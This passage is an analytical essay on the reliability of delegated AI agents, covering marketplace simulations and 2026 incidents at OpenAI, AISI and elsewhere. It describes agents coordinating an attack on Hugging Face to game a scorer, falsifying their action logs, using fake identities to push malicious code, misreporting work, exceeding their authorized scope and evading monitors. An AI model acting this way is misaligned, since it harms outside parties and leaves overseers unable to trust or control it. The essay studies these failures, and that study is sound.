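Krier's hopes for easier bargaining depend on agents getting good deals for the people they represent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulated market from Microsoft, tests whether they do. Customers' agents search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay, while other agents act for the businesses. The customers and businesses are invented, so researchers know what each customer wants and can calculate how far the agents fall short of the best possible result. They can also see how easily one agent manipulates another.

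The best models came close to the ideal result only when the search tools worked perfectly, and they did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better product. The flat-hunting agent was worth using because it compared 100 flats. If it had this bias and took the first flat offered, its client could expect only an average one.

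Competition in such a market would reward speed more than quality. Businesses would invest in answering faster, and a good restaurant with a slow agent might close. Agents can also hurt the people they represent when bargaining. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $80, there is a gain of $20 to divide. Even a loyal agent could lose the buyer nearly all of it by carelessly revealing her $100 limit.

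These failures show a lack of competence, and they come from simulations with 2025 models that newer models have since surpassed, so they may disappear. The incidents of 2026 are harder to dismiss as incompetence because the agents involved were very capable.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents could exploit software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

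According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks wanted a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the answer by the intended route, so they tried to learn how it worked. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find this out, rather than to steal the answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check, and the agents could have passed with an answer they had worked out days before.

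The agents were well organized. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and others delegated parts of theirs. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments that could teach the others something useful. Agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsification, all of it minor. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined in anyway, though at least one called the project malicious and refused.

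The vast majority of the agents using the message board at the height of the attack took part. The 700 attackers were only a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, but most of the others presumably never came across the board, so they had no opportunity to join.

METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse it. OpenAI could remove non-public information, though METR says that any removal important to its conclusions is noted. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about the text, but it stands by its claims.

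GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent played central parts. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model.

### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

Later in July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident while testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. To see the most they could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organizations, in ten of the 122 runs its *Incident Report* describes. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

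On these figures, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong, or about 21%, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the 44 involving other models. The 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and that agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

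In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

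Anthropic and Meta had also each reported agents getting out of restricted test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). AISI's agents never left theirs, since AISI had deliberately given them the internet access they misused.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

In September OpenAI found milder versions of the same behaviour in a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized task without checking with the user.

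Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still getting it to push through obstacles. A user who asks an agent to book a sold-out flight may want it to try other airlines, but doesn't want it to cancel another passenger's ticket. During training, the two behaviors can look alike because the agent persists in both.

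Another incident shows how long people can take to react even when monitoring works. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The agent used a different model from GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI paused similar work with its most capable models until it had added precautions.

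### How often agents do as they are told

Agents nearly always follow their instructions, or at least do nothing that a monitor flags. Even in AISI's unusually permissive test, 112 of the 122 runs produced no such action. Anthropic's monitor blocks only one in 47,000 decisions. Some of the blocked decisions were presumably harmless, but the monitor may also have missed some harmful ones.

Small rates matter more as tasks get longer. If each decision had the same independent chance of a block, an agent that made 1,000 decisions would have a 2% chance of at least one, and an agent that made 10,000 would have a 19% chance. Real problems probably cluster in a few difficult tasks, so most long tasks may be safer than this estimate and a few much worse. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI fit that pattern.

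Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It was also better at staying within its authorized scope. OpenAI published this assessment of its own model on the day it launched it, but the document also contains much less flattering findings, which makes it more credible.

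GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, which is one of the things monitors read. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Half as many flags could therefore mean half as much bad behaviour, or a smaller drop in bad behaviour combined with worse detection. OpenAI's other tests suggest that the model did behave better in ordinary work. But AISI found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's report on the shelved model.

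The results may differ because the models were given different tasks. A model could become more careful with everyday programming but more dangerous when given a hard hacking problem. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on honesty and scope. So far, the evidence doesn't justify assuming that each new model will need less supervision than the last.

Delegation also brings gains, which is why people keep doing it. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes having Claude design proteins that bind to particular targets. This is an early step in making many drugs, and it has historically taken a specialist weeks or months for each target. Claude succeeded for 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of its designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%.

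To have a 95% chance of at least one working design, a laboratory would have to test 19 to 29 designs at the usual success rates, but only 7 to 13 at Claude's. This assumes that designs succeed or fail independently, which they don't, because some targets are harder than others. The company reported these results itself, and a protein that binds to its target needs much more work before it can become a medicine. Still, optimists have results like this in mind when they object to delay. The task also had a clear goal and a laboratory test that the agent couldn't easily cheat on.

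### Alien values, eagerness or faulty tests

One of the three explanations people have given for the incidents is that the tests were faulty. OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and in some of AISI's runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also never told its agents not to deceive people over the internet, because that hadn't seemed necessary. AISI doesn't yet know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

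These faults help explain when the agents misbehaved, but not why they chose those actions. If a client gives a locksmith the wrong address, we expect the locksmith to ring the client, not break in next door. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still acted against outsiders. Impossible tasks and muddled instructions are also common in ordinary work, so people need agents that handle them sensibly. If an agent can't tell a real person from a fictional one, its lack of harmful intent doesn't make it much safer.

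A second explanation, which AISI favours, is that the agents were too eager to complete their tasks. AISI describes deception as a by-product of an agent persistently searching for a way through. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), which discusses AISI's report, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genies who grant wishes in ways the wisher never wanted. This explanation fits the highly persistent model at OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra, which became less lazy and less obedient at the same time.

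But calling the agents at OpenAI too eager makes them sound more loyal than they were. OpenAI wanted to know whether they could exploit certain flaws, and they tried to get a passing score without exploiting them. This is a case of Goodhart's law, since they pursued the score instead of what it was supposed to measure, like a student who forges her exam results. Eagerness also doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others cheat. They may have expected to benefit from what the group discovered, or training may have given them a broader goal of getting agents like them to pass.

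The third explanation, that the agents had alien values and wanted power for its own sake, has less support. Such agents might have tried to preserve themselves or gather resources that were useless for the task. AISI's agents made no attempt to attack its systems or break out of their test environment. Most of what the OpenAI agents did can be explained as an attempt to fool the scorer. This fits Carlsmith's observation that models mostly misbehave for recognizable reasons.

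However, an agent with hidden aims would also have reason to behave like this until it had a better opportunity to pursue them, and monitors that read its reasoning are becoming less reliable. Nobody has established what in training produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

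The evidence best supports a mixture of the first two explanations, in which agents trained to keep trying were given tasks they could not complete honestly. This is somewhat less worrying than alien values would be, but Ngo's objection requires only that agents' aims differ from ours enough to matter. A strong drive to pass a test was enough to turn about 700 of them against a company that had nothing to do with setting the test. Ngo also expected AIs to coordinate much better than people can, and these agents set up a working organization within days, although their supposed isolation should have prevented any cooperation.

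The remedies also differ by explanation. A developer can repair a faulty task or restrict an agent's internet access fairly quickly, and AISI has begun doing both. Training an agent to be persistent without overstepping is harder, because customers value persistence and may not notice the overstepping until it harms them or someone else. OpenAI did notice it in GPT-6.1 Astra and gave up a planned release, even though the model was better at finishing its work.
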